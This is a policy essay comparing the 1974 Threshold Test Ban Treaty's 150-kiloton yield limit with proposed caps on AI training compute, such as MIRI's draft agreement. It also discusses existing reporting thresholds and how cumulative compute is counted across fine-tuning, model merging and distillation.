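# Nuclear yield thresholds as a precedent for capping AI training compute

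## What did the treaty limit, and what would a compute cap limit?

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT. Both countries could still conduct underground tests up to that limit. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974.

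Some people who want to slow or stop the development of more powerful artificial intelligence now propose a similar limit, under which developers could keep training AI models but only up to a fixed amount of computation for each one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one such limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and cited the 1974 treaty as a precedent. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans at every cognitive task.

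### The 1974 treaty

A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but underground testing continued, some of it at very high yields. Between 1969 and 1973 the United States set off seven underground explosions above 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union set off 18, according to Timerbaev (2007), *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*. Roland Timerbaev represented the Soviet Foreign Ministry in the negotiations.

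Article I of the treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), required each party to prohibit, prevent and refrain from any underground nuclear weapon test above 150 kilotons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control from 31 March 1976. It also obliged each party to keep the number of its tests "to a minimum", without giving a figure, and to continue negotiating towards an end to all underground tests. On paper, then, the limit was a step towards a full ban. States concluded a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but it had not entered into force when Timerbaev wrote in 2007.

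The limit applied only to tests. Either country could keep a multi-megaton warhead or build a new one, but could not test it at full yield. Article III excluded underground explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals or storage caverns, and left them to a second agreement, which became the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976. The 1974 treaty renewed automatically every five years, and a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

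The 1974 treaty relied on "national technical means" for verification, which here meant mainly each side's own seismometers, far from the explosion. Neither side was allowed to interfere with the other's instruments. A seismometer records ground waves, and explosions of the same yield produce different waves in granite than in sedimentary rock, so an observer has to know the type of rock to convert a signal into kilotons.

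The *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* required each country to give the other the boundaries of its test sites and of the geologically distinct areas inside them. Each also had to provide the rock's density, seismic velocity, water saturation and porosity, along with the depth of the water table. After each test, the country that conducted it had to supply the coordinates.

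The most useful item was probably the calibration data. For two tests in each distinct area, a country had to disclose the yield, date, time, depth and location. Each yield had to be as close to 150 kilotons as possible and no lower than 15. By comparing the true yield of an explosion with their own recording of it, seismologists could work out how strong a signal a 150-kiloton explosion would produce in that ground. The protocol did not require a country to conduct a test just for calibration.

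The treaty also required all weapon tests to take place inside designated areas. It counted every underground nuclear explosion there as a weapon test subject to the limit, even if the country conducting it called it something else.

The treaty entered into force more than sixteen years after it was signed. The dates below come mainly from *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history by the Federation of American Scientists.

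| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 July 1974 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the treaty and its first protocol. |
| 31 March 1976 | The start date for the 150-kiloton limit in Article I. Neither country has ratified the treaty, but during 1976 each announces that it will observe the limit in the meantime. |
| 1988 | In the Joint Verification Experiment, both sides measure the yield of two nuclear tests, one in each country. |
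| June 1990 | The two governments agree on new verification protocols, which replace the originals. |
| 11 December 1990 | The treaty enters into force, together with the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty. |

Timerbaev recalled that the delegations finished the rest of the treaty text in about three weeks, leaving a blank for the limit. The Soviet weapons ministry and the Ministry of Defence had wanted a sliding quota: one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The Soviet delegation dropped this idea because the Americans would not discuss figures at that stage, such a complicated scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and a "limit" that allowed a one-megaton test would have been hard to defend in public.

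The story of how the blank became 150 comes from Timerbaev, who heard it at an embassy reception in 1984 from Bill Hyland, a former deputy to Henry Kissinger. Hyland said the American military wanted 600 kilotons, which Kissinger thought far too high. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, settled on 200. Kissinger then decided that 200 was still a little too high, and Nixon proposed 150 at the summit. Brezhnev discussed it with two colleagues in another room and accepted, though Gromyko still held out for 200. Timerbaev was not in the room and would not vouch for every detail, but he thought the account fairly reliable. If it is right, the limit was a round number that two leaders could agree on, a quarter of what the American military had wanted, and nobody derived it from physics or the design of a particular warhead.

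### Training compute, and how to count it

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these parameters. For a language model, the training program takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each next token, compares the prediction with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. The whole process is called a training run. Training the model further afterward, for instance to follow instructions or solve mathematical problems, is called post-training.

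All of this is arithmetic, and the unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The total for a run is its training compute. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N means the parameters in use.

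Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a one followed by 24 zeros, which is also the threshold that both draft treaties below would set. A developer chooses N and D when it plans the run, so it can calculate the total before the run begins.

FLOP in this sense measures an amount of computation, not its speed. How quickly a developer wants to finish a run determines how much hardware it needs. Scher and colleagues measure hardware in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of these chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week at full rated speed, and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Performing 10^24 FLOP in a month would take roughly 390 chips at full speed, and in practice a good many more, since chips in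 a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data.

### Two draft caps

The early statement of the idea is Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, a draft that Andrea Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil. It has two thresholds. Above the Moratorium Threshold, at first 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit AI systems outright, civilian and military alike. Between that and a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers could proceed if they showed that they were following suitable safeguards, for example information security, risk assessments and outside audits.

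Miotti's treaty would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above the compute threshold, whereas the 1974 treaty prohibited only tests above its yield threshold. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how little computation they took. Miotti treats compute as an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities and would have the parties review the thresholds at least once a year. He lists the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another AI treaty proposal from 2023 as models for his treaty, but not the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

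MIRI's draft of November 2025 is longer and much more detailed. Its Article IV prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need permission. Before such a run starts, the state must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's own inspectorate, and hand over the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and from China, physically present at the facility, must then both approve the run in writing, and either of them can refuse. The code may use only techniques from an approved list. The inspectorate can monitor the run while it is under way and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking. (MIRI's explanatory notes describe the middle band at one point as "reporting but not approval",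 but the article itself plainly requires approval.)

The lower limit for post-training deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers have publicly released the parameters of many of these, so a treaty can't recall them, but it might stop people from improving them very much. The draft therefore treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and caps it at a tenth of the general limit.

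| | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Tests above 150 kilotons | Systems above 10^24 FLOP | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 |
| Allowed on conditions | No band that needs permission | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, with safeguards | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, with approval and monitoring |
| No compute-based duty | Not applicable | Below 10^21 FLOP | Below 10^22 FLOP |

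The nuclear and AI designs differ most in the middle row. Below 150 kilotons, each government decided for itself what to test. The 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* added lower thresholds of 35 and 50 kilotons, above which the other side could inspect the site or measure the explosion, but it could not block an ordinary test. Under MIRI's draft, an American company could not begin a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP without a Chinese inspector's signature, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's.

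Besides capping training compute, MIRI's draft would gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities and restrict research into more efficient training methods. It would also let the inspectorate grant exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, including some above 10^24 FLOP.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a factor of three to five below some capable models with modest budgets, and more than a factor of ten below the largest. Scher and colleagues call it "slightly below" the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, citing DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 3 × 10^24. The 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, adds DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.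 These are efficient models, however, and whether the cap is only "slightly" below depends on which models are compared. According to a footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4.

MIRI deliberately proposes such a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and the mistake of setting the cap too high could not be undone. Algorithms also improve, so a run of 10^24 FLOP will probably yield a more capable model by the time any agreement takes effect than it does now. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as guesses that need further study.

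As of the end of November 2026, no cap of this kind appears to be in force anywhere. The European Union and some US states have written FLOP figures into law, but only as reporting thresholds. A developer that exceeds the figure takes on duties, but the training remains legal. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". A former government negotiator pointed out in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord does not legally require any of them to change what they do. Two of the signatories went further on 30 November. Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.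 MIRI's team concedes in the conference version that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

### What MIRI takes from the treaty

MIRI's draft includes a note on precedents for each article, and it cites the 1974 treaty briefly in the one headed "Precedent for Article IV". Most of the draft draws on other agreements, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the START treaties on strategic arms.

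Scher and colleagues write that quantitative caps are common in international agreements because a number avoids disputes over what a qualitative phrase means. Article I of the 1974 treaty contains a duty of each kind. It bans tests above 150 kilotons and requires each country to keep its tests "to a minimum". An observer could at least try to establish whether a test had exceeded 150 kilotons, but had no clear way to judge whether a country had met the second duty. Even with a numerical limit, the two governments had to agree on what to do about slight, unintended breaches, because nobody can predict a yield exactly.

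They also say the treaty served to "at least somewhat hinder" the development of larger, city-destroying warheads. The FAS history supports this, crediting the treaty with reducing the explosive force of new warheads. But Timerbaev wrote that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads, including those for missiles that carry several at once, and had much less need for very large tests. On his account, the limit mostly ruled out tests that both sides no longer needed as much. AI developers, by contrast, still expect to get better models from larger training runs, so a cap at 10^24 FLOP would block runs they very much want to do.

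As precedents for a cap set below what states are already doing, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991. They could also have cited the 1974 treaty. The two countries had carried out 25 explosions above 150 kilotons in the five years before it, so the limit did restrict existing practice, though it did not require them to destroy any weapons.

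The most important parallel for MIRI is between yield and training compute. A larger explosion needs a larger test, and as of mid-2025 a more capable and therefore more hazardous model needed a larger training run, so capping the size of tests or training runs limits the development of more powerful weapons or models. A compute cap would also lower the chance that someone accidentally crosses a dangerous level of capability without knowing beforehand where it lies, a benefit that Scher and colleagues call "non-parallel". The negotiators of 1974 did not have this worry, because they knew what a 200-kiloton explosion would do and their countries had already set off much larger ones.

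## Why cap an activity instead of banning it?

Governments had tried to end nuclear testing long before 1974. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom opened the first major talks in Geneva in 1958, but the talks failed over verification. The ground waves from an underground explosion often look like those from an earthquake, so the United States and the United Kingdom wanted the right to send inspectors, which the Soviet Union refused. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper in the Ford Library, reports that the United States had spent more than $300 million over the previous decade trying to tell explosions from earthquakes. The United States still believed that a full ban would require some inspections, and the Soviet Union still disagreed.

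A threshold avoided much of this argument because each country had to estimate the size of large explosions, mostly at known test sites, rather than prove that no explosion had happened anywhere.

Verification wasn't the only obstacle to a full ban. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, recalls that by 1974 the Soviet Union was publicly pressing for a full ban and winning credit for it. The United States resisted, he recalls, partly because it doubted that it could keep its stockpile reliable without tests. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission insisted that any treaty let the United States modernise its nuclear forces and certify the weapons it had deployed. Kissinger wrote in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (1974) that Nixon would accept a threshold of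 at least 100 kilotons and had ordered a programme to finish "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons before the limit began.

Soviet diplomats argued for a full ban, but the weapons ministry still wanted some tests above a megaton. The Soviet Union was also expanding its use of nuclear explosions for engineering, which a full ban would have put in doubt. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device, which Ifft says made the issue more urgent. Nixon was due in Moscow within weeks, and both leaders could sign a limit on yield without giving up testing.

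### Was 150 kilotons too high?

Both supporters and sceptics of arms control criticised the yield limit. Supporters thought it much too high, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, which was itself hostile to the treaty. Sceptics complained that it would freeze a Soviet lead in high-yield warheads and leave the United States with weapons poorly suited to destroying hardened military targets. These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because the limit could freeze a lead in large warheads only by stopping someone from testing them.

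The arms control supporters pointed out that both countries could go on developing weapons of up to 150 kilotons. An explosion of that size is about ten times as large as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

The treaty's defenders answered that it ended testing of a whole class of weapons. In the 1976 paper, the White House argued that the treaty stopped both countries from testing new or existing weapons above a fraction of a megaton. It also linked the explosive power of reliable, tested warheads to first-strike capability, the ability to destroy an enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. The FAS history makes the same argument in nearly the same words, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

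Test counts give a better way to judge. Timerbaev counted 25 explosions above the limit in 1969–73, or five a year for the two countries together. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests and 13 American ones for 1972–76, but one of the American tests, Cannikin, took place in 1971. Without it, the total is at least 36, or about eight or nine a year until the limit took effect at the end of March 1976. The two counts come from different sources and cover overlapping years, but the higher rate would fit a rush to finish before the deadline. The earlier rate is therefore probably the better guide to what the two countries would have done without a treaty.

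From 1976 the American and Soviet governments undertook to conduct no more tests above 150 kilotons. Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, told senators the next year that the weight of the evidence suggested the Soviet Union had kept to the limit for its first fifteen months (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties*, 1977). No exact count of violations exists for the years that followed, because the two sides argued about particular tests, and Ifft wrote long afterwards that he still did not know whether either country had sometimes exceeded the limit. But scientists could read the disputed signals as either slightly above or slightly below 150 kilotons, and a one-megaton explosion would have been much harder to dispute.

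So the number of tests clearly above the limit appears to have fallen from about five a year to none or almost none, and Ifft is right to call the limit "a real constraint". It is less certain what the limit prevented. Timerbaev's view that both countries had essentially finished their largest warheads is hard to reconcile with three Soviet tests of between 1.5 and 10 megatons in 1972–76. In the United States, multi-megaton tests no longer seemed necessary and had become unpopular. Cannikin had caused a public uproar, and tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas. The limit probably mattered most between 150 kilotons and a megaton, a range part of which the American military had wanted to keep. The critics were right about tests below 150 kilotons, which both countries continued until the early 1990s.

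### A ban, a cap and a reporting threshold

Governments that want to restrict AI have at least three instruments. They can ban an outcome, such as superintelligence, regardless of how a developer achieves it. They can set a compute cap, which makes training runs above a certain size illegal. Or they can set a reporting threshold, above which a developer may still train but has to notify someone, test its model or publish its safety plans.

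Article I of MIRI's draft bans states from developing superintelligence by any means. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would be unsafe to build a system and wait to see whether it meets that definition. Under the draft, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties will therefore assume that it was trying to create superintelligence. This lets the parties apply the ban by measuring training compute, since they cannot measure superintelligence.

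Existing law uses only reporting thresholds. President Biden introduced the first in an executive order in October 2023, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) recounts. The table compares it with the main later measures.

| Measure | Threshold in operations | What a developer must do above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
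| California SB 1047 | 10^26, with computing costs above $100 million | Meet safety requirements | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force; these duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

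Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure of this type. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can try to rebut that presumption.

The figures are also much higher than those in the treaty proposals. In Europe, a developer's duties begin at ten times the compute at which MIRI would ban training, and in California at a hundred times. In the proposals that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, international oversight would start at anything from 10^21 FLOP, in Miotti's treaty, to 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Only some proposals set a level at which development would stop. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would allow only a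 joint international laboratory to build models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25.

### The case for a cap

The most important argument for a cap is that a government can apply it before a model exists. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance and, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, others can verify the figure afterwards. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do until someone has trained it. By then, a rule about training may be too late. If a model is dangerous merely to run, governments would also have to control who runs it, which would take much more intrusive measures.

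With a cap, governments also don't have to agree on what makes a model dangerous. Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, but these tests are immature. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Righetti, a researcher who argues that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but that answering them correctly doesn't prove it can. Two rival governments could argue over results like these for months while the training continued. They could also dispute a FLOP count, but they would at least agree on what was being measured.

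Finally, a cap leaves much useful work legal. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a compute threshold can single out the most powerful models without burdening small companies and universities, because training at the frontier costs millions of dollars. MIRI's draft would allow small runs and let people keep using existing models. The 1974 treaty appealed to the American weapons agencies for a similar reason, since they could keep modernising and certifying their warheads.

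These arguments don't all support a cap equally well. Pistillo and colleagues defend a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and they warn that compute does not capture every risk. That limitation matters less when the threshold only triggers scrutiny. A harmless model that crosses a reporting threshold causes its developer some unnecessary paperwork, and a regulator who looks closely can see that it is harmless, whereas a cap would stop the same model from being built. The advantages of counting compute are therefore not enough to justify a prohibition. Its supporters also have to show that large runs are dangerous enough to stop without examining each one.

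### What a cap permits

One objection to a cap is that it makes everything below it seem acceptable. The nuclear record gives this some support. The United States decided to test weapons with design yields right up to 150 kilotons, according to the State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*. The treaty also obliged both countries to keep negotiating towards a full ban, but the Reagan administration "flatly rejected" one for the foreseeable future, according to *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987). The Soviet Union had by then stopped its own tests for eighteen months.

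According to Ifft, Reagan had cancelled the talks on a full ban that President Carter began. In 1986 he proposed to Mikhail Gorbachev that the two sides first fix the verification of the 1974 treaty and its companion, and only then discuss further limits on testing. So the threshold gave an administration that did not want a full ban something else to negotiate.

The evidence shows that a threshold can coexist for a long time with a government's refusal to go further, but it doesn't show that the threshold delayed a full ban. The United States had refused a full ban before 1974 because of concerns about verification and reliability, and Reagan might well have refused one even without the threshold. Carter opened talks on a full ban when the threshold treaty was already signed and both countries were observing its limit. Habib, asking the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to support ratification,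 argued that the treaty contained useful precedents for a full ban and that larger tests might resume if the Senate rejected it.

With AI, the same worry is that developers would treat a run just below 10^24 FLOP as officially safe. MIRI's draft partly guards against this by requiring the inspectors' approval for runs in the band below its cap.

The other objection is that a wrong number gives false assurance, and the nuclear precedent does little to answer it. If 150 kilotons was the wrong figure, the harm was that some weapons were larger than they needed to be. But if 10^24 FLOP turned out to be enough to train a dangerous model, governments might learn this only after a developer had trained one within the rules. This mistake becomes more likely as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three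 each year.

### Setting the limit below what already exists

The two limits also differ greatly in how they compare with existing activity. Most underground tests in the early 1970s were well below 150 kilotons, so the treaty prohibited only the largest. MIRI's cap would be lower than the training compute of dozens of existing models, including almost all frontier models.

This makes the AI cap much harder to accept. Habib could assure senators that the 1974 limit would not harm American security, and the weapons agencies had time to finish the large tests they considered essential. An American or Chinese official would struggle to give a similar assurance about a cap of 10^24 FLOP. People could still use existing models, so the main loss would be the better models that companies and governments expect to build next and are spending most of their money on.

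The ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would be a closer match for 150 kilotons. It would have affected far fewer of the models that existed in 2025, and would presumably be easier for governments to accept. For MIRI, though, a ceiling that high would defeat the purpose. Any limit on yield did some good, and 200 kilotons would have done only slightly less than 150, so Kissinger could bargain over the figure without making the treaty pointless. But a cap meant to prevent superintelligence has to stay below a danger level that nobody knows. If negotiators raised it from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP to win over reluctant governments, they might permit the very training runs that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

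## What counts as one explosion or one training run?

A yield limit on each test depends on a clear definition of a single test. Without one, a country whose test measured 250 kilotons could claim to have set off two 125-kiloton devices. A compute cap has the same weakness, since a developer could divide a large training run into several smaller ones and combine the results.

### How the nuclear treaties added up explosions

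The 1974 *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* limited "any underground nuclear weapon test" but did not define one. The two governments added a definition in a new protocol in 1990. A test was either a single explosion at a test site, or two or more explosions that all took place inside a circle two kilometres across and within a total of 0.1 second. The yield of a test with several explosions was the sum of their yields.

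Suppose a country set off two 100-kiloton devices one kilometre apart. If it fired them 0.05 seconds apart, they counted as one 200-kiloton test, which the treaty prohibited. If it fired them three seconds apart, they counted as two legal 100-kiloton tests. If it fired them one second apart, they still counted as two tests, but the country needed the other side's agreement on how to verify them. The protocol required such an agreement for any two tests above 35 kilotons less than two seconds apart, probably because their ground waves would overlap in a distant recording.

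Adding the yields together also made a group of explosions easier to check against the limit. If the total is below 150 kilotons, so is each explosion, and an observer doesn't need to know the individual yields. On 22 June 1988, the United States fired two devices at once in a single 750-foot shaft in Nevada. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*, the Energy Department listed their combined force as less than 150 kilotons and kept the size of each device secret. A spokesman said records back to 1968 showed only one other such case, in September 1982. The 1990 definition would have counted the two explosions as a single test, and the combined figure, if accurate, was enough to show that the test was within the limit.

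Engineers who wanted to dig a canal with nuclear explosions needed a higher total yield, because they would set off a row of charges at almost the same time. The companion treaty, the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), therefore defined a "group explosion" as two or more explosions, each no more than five seconds after the one before, at points that could be linked by straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each. A row of ten explosions could stretch 360 kilometres, last 45 seconds and still count as one group.

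Each explosion in a group was limited to 150 kilotons, and the whole group to 1,500. But a group's total could exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side could identify each explosion and determine its yield. A total of 600 kilotons might come from four explosions of 150, or from two of 50 and one of 500, which is more than three times the limit for a single explosion. A country could use an explosion that large to test a weapon. The commentary in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) notes that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful nuclear device and that of a weapon.

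The 1990 protocol to the companion treaty provided ways to tell such explosions apart. Observers could set up a temporary network of seismometers near the site to count the explosions, and place instruments close to each charge to measure its shock wave. The country conducting the explosions had to space and time them so that none disturbed the measurement of another. Under the original 1976 protocol, a group above 500 kilotons could also include no more than five explosions of 50 kilotons or less, perhaps because small explosions are hard to pick out among larger ones.

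### Further training of the same model

The European Union has the most detailed rules for adding up training compute. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

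Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower rule in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study they wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The European Commission and California's SB 53 both count the compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pre-training, its first large run, as part of the same model, even after release. If a developer pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned it twice with 1.5 × 10^24 each time, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing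 that the model would cross the threshold. SB 53 also adds the compute from the original run to that from any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

The EU rule is different when another company modifies the model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, that company may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set fixed thresholds to use instead.

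The one-third threshold is generous. Suppose five companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent to the compute of the version it received. The total would reach about 3.7 times the original, though no company had exceeded one-third. The fraction is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission might still investigate such a case. This gap also matters less in a law that imposes duties than it would in one that caps compute.

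MIRI's draft relies instead on its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. In a version of the draft written as a treaty, Article II defines post-training but doesn't specify whether successive runs count together toward the limit. On a literal reading, a developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10^23, without exceeding it. Inspectors would have to approve all ten, however, and could refuse when they saw that the combined total would exceed the limit.

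Smaller runs would avoid even that check. A hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would reach the same total, and each would be below the level that requires permission. This would take almost two years at full rated speed on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The definition would still be better if it added up all the post-training a model receives.

Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if together they used less than 20 per cent of the total compute. They consider this reasonable for a threshold that regulators think of in powers of ten. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could use the same allowance to report a run of 1.24 × 10^24 FLOP as legal.

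### Merged models

A developer can also train several models separately and then merge them. The simplest method is to average their parameters, so a parameter that is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another becomes 0.3 in the merged model. The averaging takes almost no computation.

Take five models that each took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just below MIRI's cap. Together they took

5 × (9 × 10^23) = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

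which is four and a half times the cap. The Commission would count all of this towards the merged model, because its guidelines include the computation behind every set of parameters that a developer combines.

Erben and colleagues would also add up the compute but count any shared part only once. If all five models began as copies of a base model that took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and each then had 10^23 FLOP of its own training, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

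They give a different answer if the developer joins the models into a mixture of experts, a larger model that uses only some of its parts for each token. They would then count only the largest component, here 9 × 10^23 FLOP, because the combined model may mostly draw on abilities its parts already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but had seen no evidence that this would become common. The Commission's wording seems to rule this out, since it also covers existing parameters built into a new model.

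| Rule | How it counts the five merged models |
|---|---|
| European Commission | One model, 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Erben and colleagues, averaged parameters | One model, 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the five share no training |
| Erben and colleagues, mixture of experts | One model, 9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear: no explicit rule for merging |
| MIRI's definitions | Apparently five separate runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP |

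MIRI defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters through search or learning. Averaging finished parameters involves neither, so the five runs would each be legal and merging their results would not count as another run.

This is awkward because the merged model would exceed only MIRI's limit. Its total of 4.5 × 10^24 is well below the EU and California thresholds, so it would not matter in this case if those rules handled merging wrongly. MIRI's inspectors could refuse to approve the fourth or fifth run if they suspected a plan to merge the models, but they would have to rely on their own judgement rather than the definition.

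It's uncertain how much a developer would gain from merging. Erben and colleagues expect diminishing returns, so the merged model would probably be weaker than one trained in a single run of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the compute would therefore overstate what the model can do. For a cap, that still seems better than ignoring merging, which is safe only as long as the technique doesn't improve much.

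### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student takes 9 × 10^23. Neither the European Commission nor Erben and colleagues would add the teacher's training to the student's total. At most, they would count the computation used to generate the student's training material.

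There are good practical reasons not to add a teacher model's full training compute to its student's total. Erben and colleagues mention Ultrafeedback, a project that used 17 different models to create training data. Many were closed models whose developers had not disclosed their compute, and nobody can say how much of each model's training ended up in the data. Adding the full total would also give absurd results, because a small student that took 10^20 FLOP to train would count as a model of more than 10^25 FLOP if it had learned from a frontier model.

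Under a cap, however, leaving out the teacher's compute creates a serious gap. Any existing model above 10^24 FLOP could act as a teacher. If a developer trained such a model further, MIRI's lower limit for post-training would apply. But a student has new parameters, so its developer could argue that training it is a new run with the full allowance of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's inspectors could still reject the run, but not on the basis of its FLOP count.

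Distillation is one use of synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model produces. The preamble to the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count towards cumulative compute. The Commission applies this to data that the public cannot access, and includes samples the developer discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

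The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data. This makes sense for a company that collects text from the internet without knowing who or what wrote it. But a developer could apparently lower its total by publishing the data it had generated.

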